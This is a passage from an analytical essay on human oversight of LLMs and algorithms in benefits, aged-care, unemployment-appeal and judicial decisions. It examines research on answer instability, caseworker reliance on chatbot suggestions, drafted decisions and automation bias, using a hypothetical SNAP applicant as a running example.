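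A model can give different answers to the same question even when the wording is identical. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models which side should win in 500 US appeals that had split the judges. They put each question to each model 20 times, using the settings that should make its answers most predictable. Claude 3.5 still changed its answer on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight they gave each argument, as two conscientious judges' opinions might. A caseworker who asks only once won't know that the model might also give the opposite answer.

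Newer models seem more consistent. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models gave the same answer five times out of five on 89% to 97% of questions from the US law school admission test. When they were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer every time, so asking again would not have exposed the error. Each question has one correct answer and doesn't require applying a statute, so these results are a poor guide to cases like Ms A's.

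An assistant can also change while the law stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests models on rules with exceptions inside exceptions. SNAP's household definition has a similar structure, because its exception for some disabled older people has its own income limit. On a three-level rule in the paper's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% in March 2026 and 98.5% in April, under the same model name. An agency that had tested the assistant in March would not have been using quite the same system in April. In the March tests, the models never declared an ineligible applicant eligible, so all their mistakes affected people who qualified.

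When the law changes, models tend to apply the new version. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), nine model configurations all scored above 70% on cases under a current law and below 25% on cases governed by an earlier version. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol got 41% of the earlier-law cases right at its low effort setting and 33% at its maximum. Benefits agencies often need to apply the old law, for example in an appeal or when they claim back an overpayment from several years ago.

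### When most models choose the same reading

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) suggests that LLMs would not preserve the variety of human interpretation. Three trained examiners and 26 LLMs graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules did not cover a point, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings. Twenty-two of the LLMs graded in or near the majority's range, and none consistently adopted the minority reading. The sample is small, and agreeing with most examiners is not in itself a fault. But an official with a minority view is sometimes right, and a state that replaced its caseworkers' readings with an LLM's could lose that view.

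This is compatible with the results on wording, because models may converge on one reading of the same text and still give different answers when caseworkers describe similar applicants differently. Ms A could then lose because of how a caseworker happened to describe her, and no one in the system would hold the alternative reading firmly enough to object.

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for the general problem, in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and an LLM settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about meaning. Officials must settle on one too, since Ms A's household size has to be 1 or 2, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions do this all the time. They see three differences: a cheap model applies its tendencies on a huge scale, users tend to treat its polished reply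 as the final answer, and an institution normally settles a meaning through a known procedure, with an identifiable author whom others can challenge. An agency could partly restore that procedure by publishing its reading of "customarily" under an official's name and instructing the assistant to use it. The assistant would then work more like a rule engine, and the agency would again have to decide the meaning in advance.

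### The SNAP chatbot experiment

For human oversight, what caseworkers do with a model's answers matters more than how the model performs alone. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran a randomised experiment on this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for SNAP and other programmes and had four years' experience on average.

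The researchers first built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. They took the topics from federal data on the errors state agencies make, had GPT-4 draft the questions, and had specialists in SNAP quality control revise them and confirm the answers. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which is allowed only if the client is over 60 or disabled.

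Each caseworker answered 45 questions between May and July 2025. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could set the share that were correct, from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others.

| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
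| 53–73% correct | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 51 | 76% |

The best suggestions raised scores by 27 percentage points. Even the worst helped a little on average, because caseworkers without help got about half the questions wrong. But once the accuracy of the suggestions passed about 80%, scores rose more slowly than accuracy, and above 90% they hardly rose at all. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored just 65%.

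The researchers found that wrong suggestions did a lot of damage on the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers were shown one.

| Difficulty | Questions | Score with no suggestion | With a correct one | With a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 11 | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 20 | 22% | 68% | 13% |

These figures show roughly how good a chatbot has to be before it helps. If caseworkers score *b* without a suggestion, *c* with a correct one and *w* with a wrong one, a chatbot that is right with probability *q* raises their score only if

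*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *w* > *b*, which means *q* > (*b* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

To help caseworkers, the chatbot needs to be right only about 17% of the time on hard questions, but about 56% on medium questions and about 81% on easy ones. An assistant can therefore be very useful for unfamiliar rules and still make caseworkers worse at applying the ones they know. The threshold for easy questions is uncertain because it is based on four questions. Gosciak and colleagues also classified questions as easy because the control group had done well on them, so some of that group's 75% score may be luck, which would exaggerate the damage.

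Caseworkers took about as long with a suggestion as without one (37 seconds versus 38 for the typical question). Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and the rate of agreement did not differ significantly with the quality of the chatbot. Caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot before were slightly more likely to agree again.

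### Better answers from people who could not judge the advice

For someone who cares mainly about results, this experiment supports relying on the chatbot. Its help raised the average score from 49% to 70%, and a client benefits from correct advice whoever worked out the rule. The plateau strengthens the case, because caseworkers whose suggestions were 96% to 100% correct would have scored about 20 points higher if they had accepted all of them. Caseworkers in this group rejected correct suggestions far more often than they caught wrong ones, which is the kind of harm Huq expects from human review.

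Defenders of human interpretation can cite the correlation of 0.04. If caseworkers cannot distinguish a chatbot that is right half the time from one that is always right, their approval adds little assurance about any particular answer. Believing that the chatbot was accurate was also the best predictor of a caseworker's score, ahead of experience. This is probably because trusting caseworkers followed more suggestions, which usually raised their scores whether or not they understood the rule. If an update made the chatbot worse, the same caseworkers would probably make more errors by following it.

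These results give either side only limited support. Every question had one answer that two specialists had confirmed, so the experiment barely tested words like "customarily", on which specialists might disagree. Caseworkers scored lower, with or without suggestions, on the few questions where the answer depended on the client's circumstances, which are the closest to Ms A's case. The researchers also asked caseworkers not to use outside tools such as Google, so the experiment measured whether they could recognise a wrong answer from what they already knew, not whether they would catch it by checking the regulation.

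The suggestions were in some ways better than a real chatbot's, because specialists had picked the most helpful correct ones and nobody had to write prompts. Nava's actual chatbot answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% of a subset when it had to answer in its own words. The specialists had also picked the most plausible wrong suggestions, which may have made the errors harder to spot than usual. About 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check, though this didn't change the overall pattern.

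The participants also don't decide who gets SNAP. Eligibility workers in state agencies have more training in SNAP and handle fewer other programmes, so they might be better at resisting wrong suggestions. However, the topics came from errors those workers had made.

### Adding a citation

One remedy is for the chatbot to quote the rule and cite its source, so that the caseworker can check it. Gosciak and colleagues think this might help, and cite earlier research in which citations increased people's trust in a chatbot's answers. More trust would be useful above the plateau, where caseworkers ignore good advice, but harmful when the advice is wrong. In follow-up work, the researchers are studying whether citations also improve accuracy.

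A citation can be real and still not support the answer. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested legal research tools on whether states may recover overpaid SNAP benefits by deducting them from unemployment benefits. For Alaska, Westlaw's AI tool answered yes and cited three sections of statute and a regulation. None of them authorises the deduction, and the regulation covers only collection within SNAP. To catch the error, a caseworker would have to read all four provisions and notice that each lacks this authorisation. A caseworker who checked only that the provisions existed would become more confident in the wrong answer.

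Suppose a software assistant tells Ms A's caseworker that Ms A belongs to her daughter's household, and quotes the federal definition word for word with the right section number. The caseworker can verify the quotation in seconds, but the same definition applies whether or not Ms A belongs to that household. The caseworker still needs to check whether Ms A's Sunday dinners meet the "customarily" requirement, which a citation can't establish.

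The quotation still gives the caseworker a chance to take that step themselves. Someone who reads the definition carefully will see that it is about buying and preparing food, and may realise that nobody has asked Ms A who does the shopping. An answer without the text would not prompt that thought. But the caseworker has already seen a conclusion, which risks automation bias. They also see only the passage that the assistant chose, so they may never learn of any exception or state policy elsewhere in the manual that would help Ms A.

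How often caseworkers would read this way depends on their workload. Gosciak and colleagues note that checking a citation takes time, resources and motivation, all of which may be scarce in a real office. They suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for the questions with the greatest consequences for a client, such as eligibility.

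## Software that weighs the evidence and drafts the decision

Some agencies go beyond giving officials an assistant to consult. They use software to propose the outcome of a case, or to write the decision and its reasons, so the official starts from evidence that software has already weighed. In Ms A's case, that evidence would be the interview notes, which record that she cooks for herself most days, and the letter, which says that the family eats together.

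### A score and a draft for Ms A

The older way to automate weighing is a score with fixed weights. Someone expresses each factor as a number *x*, multiplies it by a weight *w*, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold *t*:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > *t*.

Suppose an agency scores the evidence that someone belongs to a relative's household. Sharing an address adds 1 point, a document mentioning shared meals adds 3, and a statement that the applicant cooks separately subtracts 2. The agency treats anyone with more than 1 point as part of the household. Ms A scores 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so her daughter's income counts. If the document added only 1 point, she would score 0 and be a household of one.

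These weights are crude. A sworn statement and a scribbled note each add 3 points, and the score can't account for the possibility that the family eats together only on Sundays. But if the agency publishes the weights, Ms A's adviser can ask why a letter counts for more than an interview, and any change to that weight would apply to every later applicant.

An LLM can take account of details like these because it works from the text itself. But its draft presents a finished weighing without any weights. An invented refusal might read:

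> The applicant states that she cooks for herself most days, but a letter on file records that the family eats together. The letter carries more weight than her own account because it is independent of this claim. She therefore purchases and prepares food with her daughter and is not a separate household.

A busy caseworker could easily approve this draft, because it mentions both pieces of evidence and gives a plausible reason for relying on one. But nothing in the file shows who wrote the letter or why, so the software made up the claim that it is independent. The two statements also don't conflict, since Ms A can cook for herself most days and eat with her family on the others. The last sentence treats eating together as buying and preparing food together, which is the legal test.

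The same model could probably write an equally fluent grant, on the grounds that Ms A's account is first-hand and the letter doesn't say how often the family eats together. The caseworker can't find out how much the letter counted by reading the refusal more closely, because "greater weight" may not correspond to any quantity in the model's calculation. The agency could find out more by removing the letter and running the case again, but a caseworker with a single draft and a queue of other files is unlikely to do that.

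### The reasons required in *Loomis*

People can't always inspect how a score was calculated. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Its developer treated how it weighed each factor as a trade secret. Eric Loomis argued that this secrecy, and the tool's reliance on data about groups, violated his right to due process.

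The court rejected his claim but limited how judges may use the tool, as Daly explains in *Artificial Administration in Action*. A COMPAS score can't be the "determinative factor" in a sentence, and the judge has to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Daly sees this as an attempt to keep moral judgement in sentencing while letting a tool inform it, but he doubts the compromise will last, partly because of automation bias.

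The duty to explain a sentence has some effect when a judge uses a tool like COMPAS, because its bar chart contains no reasons and the judge has to find them in the case and write them down. An LLM can supply the reasons as well. A judge could then meet the requirement on paper by signing a draft that lists several independent factors, even though the software selected all of them.

### Australia's aged-care algorithm

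In Australia, the dispute is about whether an official may depart from the software's result at all. An assessor visits or telephones an older person who needs help at home and records their health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another sets the person's priority. According to HelloCare (2025), there are eight funding levels for ongoing support, and the health department insists that the tool is rule-based and not AI. The tool's output is much closer to a score than to an LLM draft, because fixed rules determine how the assessor's answers combine.

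The law still treats a human as the decision-maker. According to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), assessment delegates decide the classification but must use "criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules". As Liao writes in a guide for older people, the assessor cannot change the result even when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong.

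Staff had expected to have this power. A guide for assessors from May 2025 allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove overrides was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The government presented that budget in May 2024, so it had decided to remove the power about a year before the guide came out. The removal took effect on 1 November 2025.

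At the inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they couldn't override the algorithm. The minister, Sam Rae, had told Parliament in February that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input; it relies on assessors documenting their advice" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, quotes the exchange). Rae has a point, because an assessor who records how well someone manages the stairs is interpreting what they see, and the result depends on that interpretation. But the assessor has no say in how much difficulty with stairs should count relative to memory problems, or whether the total makes sense for this person.

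The department has since let assessors reopen and amend an assessment. Critics in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* call this a workaround. Editing helps if the assessor recorded something wrongly. But if the assessor thinks the rules weigh correct answers badly, they could change the result only by altering those answers. The Colorado caseworkers who typed in fictitious data were in much the same position.

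There is a serious argument for refusing overrides. The department describes standardisation as a way to share limited funding consistently and equitably. An assessor who has just met a frail person has a strong reason to raise that person's funding level, and doesn't meet the people who may wait longer as a result. Assessors would also vary in how they used the power to override, as the asylum judges in Miami did with their own powers.

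The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, was not persuaded, and found in a report published on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal framework, and might still not. One family complained to him that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

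Orange City Life also reports that many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate. But according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman did not test whether they were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 completed assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. An analysis in Aged Care Insite adds that the tool combines 11 validated instruments whose errors compound, and that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people need. So nobody has shown that the algorithm allocates care better or worse than assessors would.

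Senators voted in July 2026 to reinstate the override, but assessors still had no such power when the Ombudsman reported in October. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027 and has announced an independent review of the algorithms, due in the first half of that year. In November a Senate committee called for the law to be changed to allow human intervention during assessment (HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*). Someone too ill to pursue a review afterwards would benefit only if the assessor could intervene during the assessment.

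### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In Nevada's employment department, by contrast, the official can reject everything the software produces. A referee hears an appeal about unemployment benefits over Zoom, and software transcribes the hearing. A Google-run tool then compares the transcript with relevant cases and state and federal law, and recommends a decision, which the referee verifies (Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025). The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals (Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*).

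The referee is better placed than a caseworker who gets a file from a stranger, because the referee has heard the claimant and the employer and may remember an answer that looks unimportant in the transcript. But the tool now reviews the evidence, checks the law and writes the ruling, tasks the department previously gave only to people.

*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, in The Nevada Independent, reports that officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a person. Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. A drafted ruling would therefore take 15 to 35 minutes, which would save a lot of time on a three-hour case but add time to a ten-minute one. In complex cases, where the saving is greatest, the referee would spend much less time with the evidence.

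The contract requires a success rate of 90%, measured as the share of decisions that state workers judge to be correct. The department wants a slightly higher rate. An overall rate can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claimants are entitled to benefits. A tool that was right about 693 of the 700 who aren't entitled, but only 207 of the 300 who are, would be right in 900 cases and meet the target. It would also draft refusals for 93 people who should be paid, almost a third of those entitled.

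The department tested the tool on old appeals. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to draw on all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, says staff have fixed these problems. Even when a draft matches the old ruling, its reasoning may be unsound, because it can reach the right outcome while citing the wrong statute.

Another difficulty in unemployment appeals is that the two sides may argue with very different skill. An employer may submit a well-organised written statement, while a dismissed worker gives a halting account that looks even worse in a transcript. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), one model generates arguments for a party, and another receives them with the facts of the case and decides how a court should rule. A similar set-up could help an agency test whether the quality of the argument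 affects the draft decision. The agency could keep the facts the same, vary the argument and see how often the draft changes.

It is unclear whether the tool is in regular use. According to a Nevada Independent report, reprinted on 10 March in Arab Times as *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), the department was expected to start using it "in the coming weeks". In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll writes that the department has already rolled it out. But he gives no start date or figures from live cases, and his details about the tool's accuracy repeat those in the March report. He predicts that referees who keep rejecting drafts will come to be seen as a bottleneck. That seems plausible, and the department could check it by publishing how often each referee rejects or substantially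 changes a draft.

### A tax judge who used Copilot

A British tax judge has described a much narrower use of an LLM. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), taxpayers asked the First-tier Tribunal to order the tax authority to disclose documents. Judge Christopher McNall allowed the application in part and stated in the decision that he had used AI to produce it. According to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he mainly used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the documents, treated the summaries "only as a first-draft", and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research, and he took responsibility for the decision.

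McNall also explained why this application suited the method. It was a discrete procedural matter that he decided without a hearing, and the written submissions and other papers before him contained everything the parties had to say. He added, in a passage that Legal Futures also quotes, that he had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest or credible.

Ms A's case doesn't meet most of these conditions. It involves an interview, the file may not contain everything she has to say, and the drafted refusal depends on whether to believe her account or a letter. McNall's approach therefore offers little support for drafting decisions like hers, even though both uses could be called "AI with human review". His disclosure is worth copying more widely, because the parties in *Evans* know that software condensed their submissions and can look for a missing argument. Asylum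 applicants in the UK can't do that if nobody tells them about the summary.

### How GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared the LLM GPT-4o with human judges. They gave it an appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The experiment's four versions combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal of the defendant with a lower court decision that was consistent or inconsistent with precedent.

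The judges' decisions varied with the defendant, and the precedent had no detectable effect. They upheld one defendant's conviction about 45 percentage points more often than the other's. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant. Law students in the same experiment had behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked, and they describe it as a formalist.

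Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a different case, a dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. In another experiment, 61 federal judges had decided the same dispute. GPT-5 always reached the result that the researchers treated as legally correct, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. The judges showed no clear tendency to favour the more sympathetic party, so the earlier finding about sympathy may not hold for judges in general.

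These results are encouraging for anyone who shares Volokh's view that output is what counts. The defendant's appeal as a person was legally irrelevant in the war crimes case, and an applicant for food assistance shouldn't do better because the caseworker likes her. Someone who values human judgement might reply that judges, unlike a strict formalist, sometimes soften a rule that works badly in a particular case. But it is hard to present the judges' behaviour in this experiment as an example of that, because the defendant's personal characteristics were irrelevant to the legal issue.

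In both experiments, the researchers supplied the facts and varied the law or the parties. The LLMs had little conflicting evidence to weigh, so the results don't show whether an LLM would give the right weight to an undated letter and a claimant's own account. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) looks at biases that could distort such a judgement, including the tendency to see victims as more moral. Its preliminary findings suggest that LLMs avoid some human biases and could make decisions modestly fairer. However, that tendency was elevated, and results differed enough between models and between runs to limit the immediate use of LLMs in court.

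### When the reasons won't write

Judges often say that writing reasons is part of deciding. The English Court of Appeal held in *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (2000) that a duty to give reasons "concentrates the mind" and makes a sound decision more likely. American judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they try to justify a conclusion that seemed right at first and cannot.

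Ms A's refusal shows how this could happen. A caseworker inclined to refuse her would have to complete a sentence like "I prefer the letter because". They would need to know who wrote the letter, so they would look for a name or a date and might find neither. In the next sentence, they would have to connect eating together with buying and preparing food, and nothing in the file does that. At this point many caseworkers would ring Ms A.

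A caseworker who edits the LLM's draft starts with both sentences already written. They can still ask whether the letter is independent, but the task doesn't force them to. People who are editing also tend to focus on what is on the page, so the caseworker may improve the wording of the second sentence without noticing that a finding about who buys the food is missing.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a draft can change what people think. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The participants were members of the public writing about a general question, so an official applying a legal test to a file might be harder to sway.

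The benefits of writing are also easy to exaggerate. The legal scholar Chad Oldfather, drawing on research in psychology, argued in 2008 that putting a judgement into words helps with some kinds of decision but can impair others, particularly those that rest on impressions people find hard to describe. More direct evidence comes from the war crimes experiment, in which the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics, which had made the largest difference to the outcome. Although writing can expose a gap in an argument, it did not expose this influence, which the judges may not have known about.

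The claim is credible in a limited form. Having to write the decision would probably help a caseworker notice that no one knows who wrote the letter. It would help less if the caseworker disbelieves Ms A because of her manner and can find a respectable reason to give instead.

### Drafts written by staff

Civil servants draft decisions for ministers, clerks write the first versions of many American judicial opinions, and courts accept such help within limits. Governments have worked this way for generations, which suggests that a decision-maker's signature can have value even when someone else drafted the reasons.

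In US disability benefit cases, a Social Security Administration judge holds the hearing, weighs the evidence and decides the outcome, then gives a staff member instructions for writing the decision. An agency could have an LLM do this writing. The official would then keep much more control over the decision than one who receives a recommendation first.

Even then, the official could miss a warning that the reasons don't support the decision. A human writer who can't make a judge's reasons work may go back and tell the judge. An LLM told to justify a refusal will usually produce a justification, and a more capable model may produce a better one for a bad refusal. Developers can instruct the model to report weak points first, and current models may well be good at finding them. But this only helps if the official wants that report and has time to reopen the case.

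This answer doesn't justify every traditional signature. A minister who approves a recommendation in a minute depends on the civil servant who worked through the file, and there may be no such person when an LLM produces the recommendation. Nevada's referees have at least heard the evidence, but the tool drafts the ruling before they have had to state their own reasons.

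## What a human reviewer can still catch

A referee in Nevada can reject any draft, and a caseworker can disregard any summary, but they may not do so when they should. Suppose Ms A's caseworker receives the line "lives and eats with family". To correct it, the caseworker has to open the interview notes, notice that Ms A cooks for herself most days, and act on that, perhaps by ringing her or rejecting a draft refusal. If the caseworker misses any of these steps, they sign a decision that contains the error.

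### Nineteen corrections out of ninety

The chance that a reviewer corrects a flawed summary is the product of three probabilities. Noticing counts only among the sources that the reviewer opens, and acting only among the flaws that the reviewer notices:

P(corrected) = P(open) × P(notice | open) × P(act | notice).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 files, 90 have flawed summaries. That 9% is the share that specialists removed in the Home Office pilot, and the other figures are assumptions. Reviewers check the source in 30% of cases, notice the flaw in 80% of the flawed cases they check, and act on 90% of the flaws they notice. They therefore check the source for 27 of the flawed summaries, notice about 22 flaws and correct about 19 (90 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 19.4), which leaves about 71 uncorrected.

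When these reviewers open the source, they find four out of five flaws, but they never open it for 63 of the 90 flawed summaries. The table shows what happens if the agency perfects one step and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Change | Flawed summaries corrected | Flawed summaries that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 71 |
| Reviewers open every source | 65 | 25 |
| Reviewers notice every flaw in the sources they open | 24 | 66 |
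| Reviewers act on every flaw they notice | 22 | 68 |

Opening the sources matters most here because it has the lowest probability, and so the most room to improve. If reviewers opened 90% of the sources but noticed only 30% of the flaws, improving detection would help most. An 80% chance of noticing a flaw may be too high for omissions, since the reviewer has to notice that a sentence in a 50-page transcript is missing from the summary.

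The calculation assumes that reviewers open the source equally often for flawed and sound summaries. This is reasonable for a line like "lives and eats with family", which looks normal. More reviewers would probably check the file if a claim were strange or contradictory.

The probabilities also affect each other. If the agency tells reviewers to open every source but gives them no extra time, they will skim. If their chance of noticing a flaw then dropped from 80% to 24%, they would correct 19 summaries, as many as before.

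### Claims signed in bulk at Cigna

The best-known report of people signing decisions without opening the file is about Cigna, a private health insurer. In March 2023, the US newsrooms ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PxDx system, which compared the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's list didn't accept the combination, the claim went into a batch for a company doctor to reject. Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

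All those denials together would have taken about 100 hours. Someone reading at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors clicked and submitted whole batches without opening patient files. However good the doctors may have been at spotting errors in a medical record, they couldn't catch errors in files they didn't open.

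Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx used simple sorting technology to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it came after treatment. A patient could still be left with the bill. Cigna's reply is more persuasive for claims that failed only because someone had typed the wrong code, since a doctor would learn little about that from the medical record. It is less persuasive for a patient who had an unusual medical reason for a test, because that reason would be in the record and not in the code.

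Patients brought a class action in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge ruled on whether the claims were legally adequate and did not decide whether the doctors had failed to read the files.

The figures for officials are much less extreme. Home Office caseworkers who had a summary still spent roughly 49 minutes reviewing a transcript, and Nevada expects its referees to spend 10 to 30 minutes on a drafted ruling. But ten minutes is only enough to read about 2,400 words, and an hour-long hearing can easily run to 9,000. A referee who listened carefully may not need the whole transcript, but couldn't compare the draft with all of it in that time. Time per case only sets an upper limit on how much someone read, so neither figure shows how often reviewers go back to the source.

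### What reviewers notice

Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system didn't raise an alert. For example, a caseworker never asks who buys Ms A's food because the summary flags no gap. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it. For example, a caseworker reads that Ms A cooks for herself but still approves the drafted refusal.

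In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight that policies ask of them. In a London trial of live facial recognition, for example, police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. Of the 41 policy documents Green examines, some restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 rely on the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He warns that requiring human oversight can give agencies a false sense of security and lend legitimacy to a flawed tool.

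Much of this research concerns risk scores and predictions, where the reviewer often has no source to check the prediction against. But a caseworker who doubts a summary can open the transcript. The research is therefore a better guide to how people respond to a machine's advice than to how well they check a text.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on what they call automation bias and selective adherence. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made it, others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in this sense. Participants could still have given both too much weight, because the comparison only measures whether they defer more to an algorithm than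 to a person. They were also shown the conflicting evidence, which a caseworker may have to look for.

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the second experiment, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether an algorithm or an expert made the prediction. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the effect could return as memories of the scandal fade.

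Police officers may respond to advice in a similar way. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. This is reassuring when the officer is right and the software is wrong, but an officer is unlikely to question a mistaken assumption that the software shares.

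The average rate at which reviewers notice errors can hide such differences. A caseworker who believes that older people living with relatives nearly always share meals might catch a summary that wrongly listed Ms A as a household of one, but accept one that wrongly included her in her daughter's household. If reviewers noticed 95% of the errors that surprised them and 65% of those that confirmed what they expected, and both kinds were equally common, the average would be the 80% in the example. Applicants who fit the stereotype would bear most of the errors that reviewers missed.

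### Call workers who could see past the score

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real work comes from Allegheny County, whose child-welfare hotline uses the family screening tool described earlier. Call workers use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a glitch gave it some wrong inputs, mostly zeros that database queries returned by mistake. Workers therefore saw some scores that were too high or too low, which created an unplanned test of whether they could catch errors.

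*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. The study left out cases where the law required an investigation.

Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the displayed score was too low, and around 30% otherwise. The visits that followed suggest that the workers were often right. Social workers opened a case in more than half of the investigated referrals in this range whose score was too low, and in 15% of the others.

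The workers were worse at recognising scores that were too high, and clearly corrected for them only in the top range. The system labelled the highest-risk referrals "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. Workers sent 66% of all referrals with this label for investigation, compared with 57% of those labelled by mistake.

Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, but they may not have recognised all of these as mistakes. They also declined to investigate many referrals that the tool had labelled correctly, for reasons such as limited resources or what the caller had said. Overall, 34% of the labelled referrals went uninvestigated, so a worker who couldn't tell a mistaken label from a correct one would still have overridden about a third of the mistaken ones. The gap between 43% and 34% is better evidence that workers recognised some mistakes, though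 it slightly understates the difference between mistaken and correct labels because the 34% includes both.

The workers had a great advantage in carrying out the three steps. They had the information from the call, which the score didn't include, and they could look up the correct records in the county's data system. They didn't need to suspect the score before consulting another source. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

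A caseworker who reads Ms A's summary is in a weaker position to catch errors unless they also conducted the interview. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a tool that displayed a score without the inputs behind it. They suggest that seeing the inputs might have helped workers spot the glitch, but that workers might also have trusted this condensed version of the data and stopped looking at the original. An LLM summary is also a condensed version, and it is much easier to read than a table of inputs.

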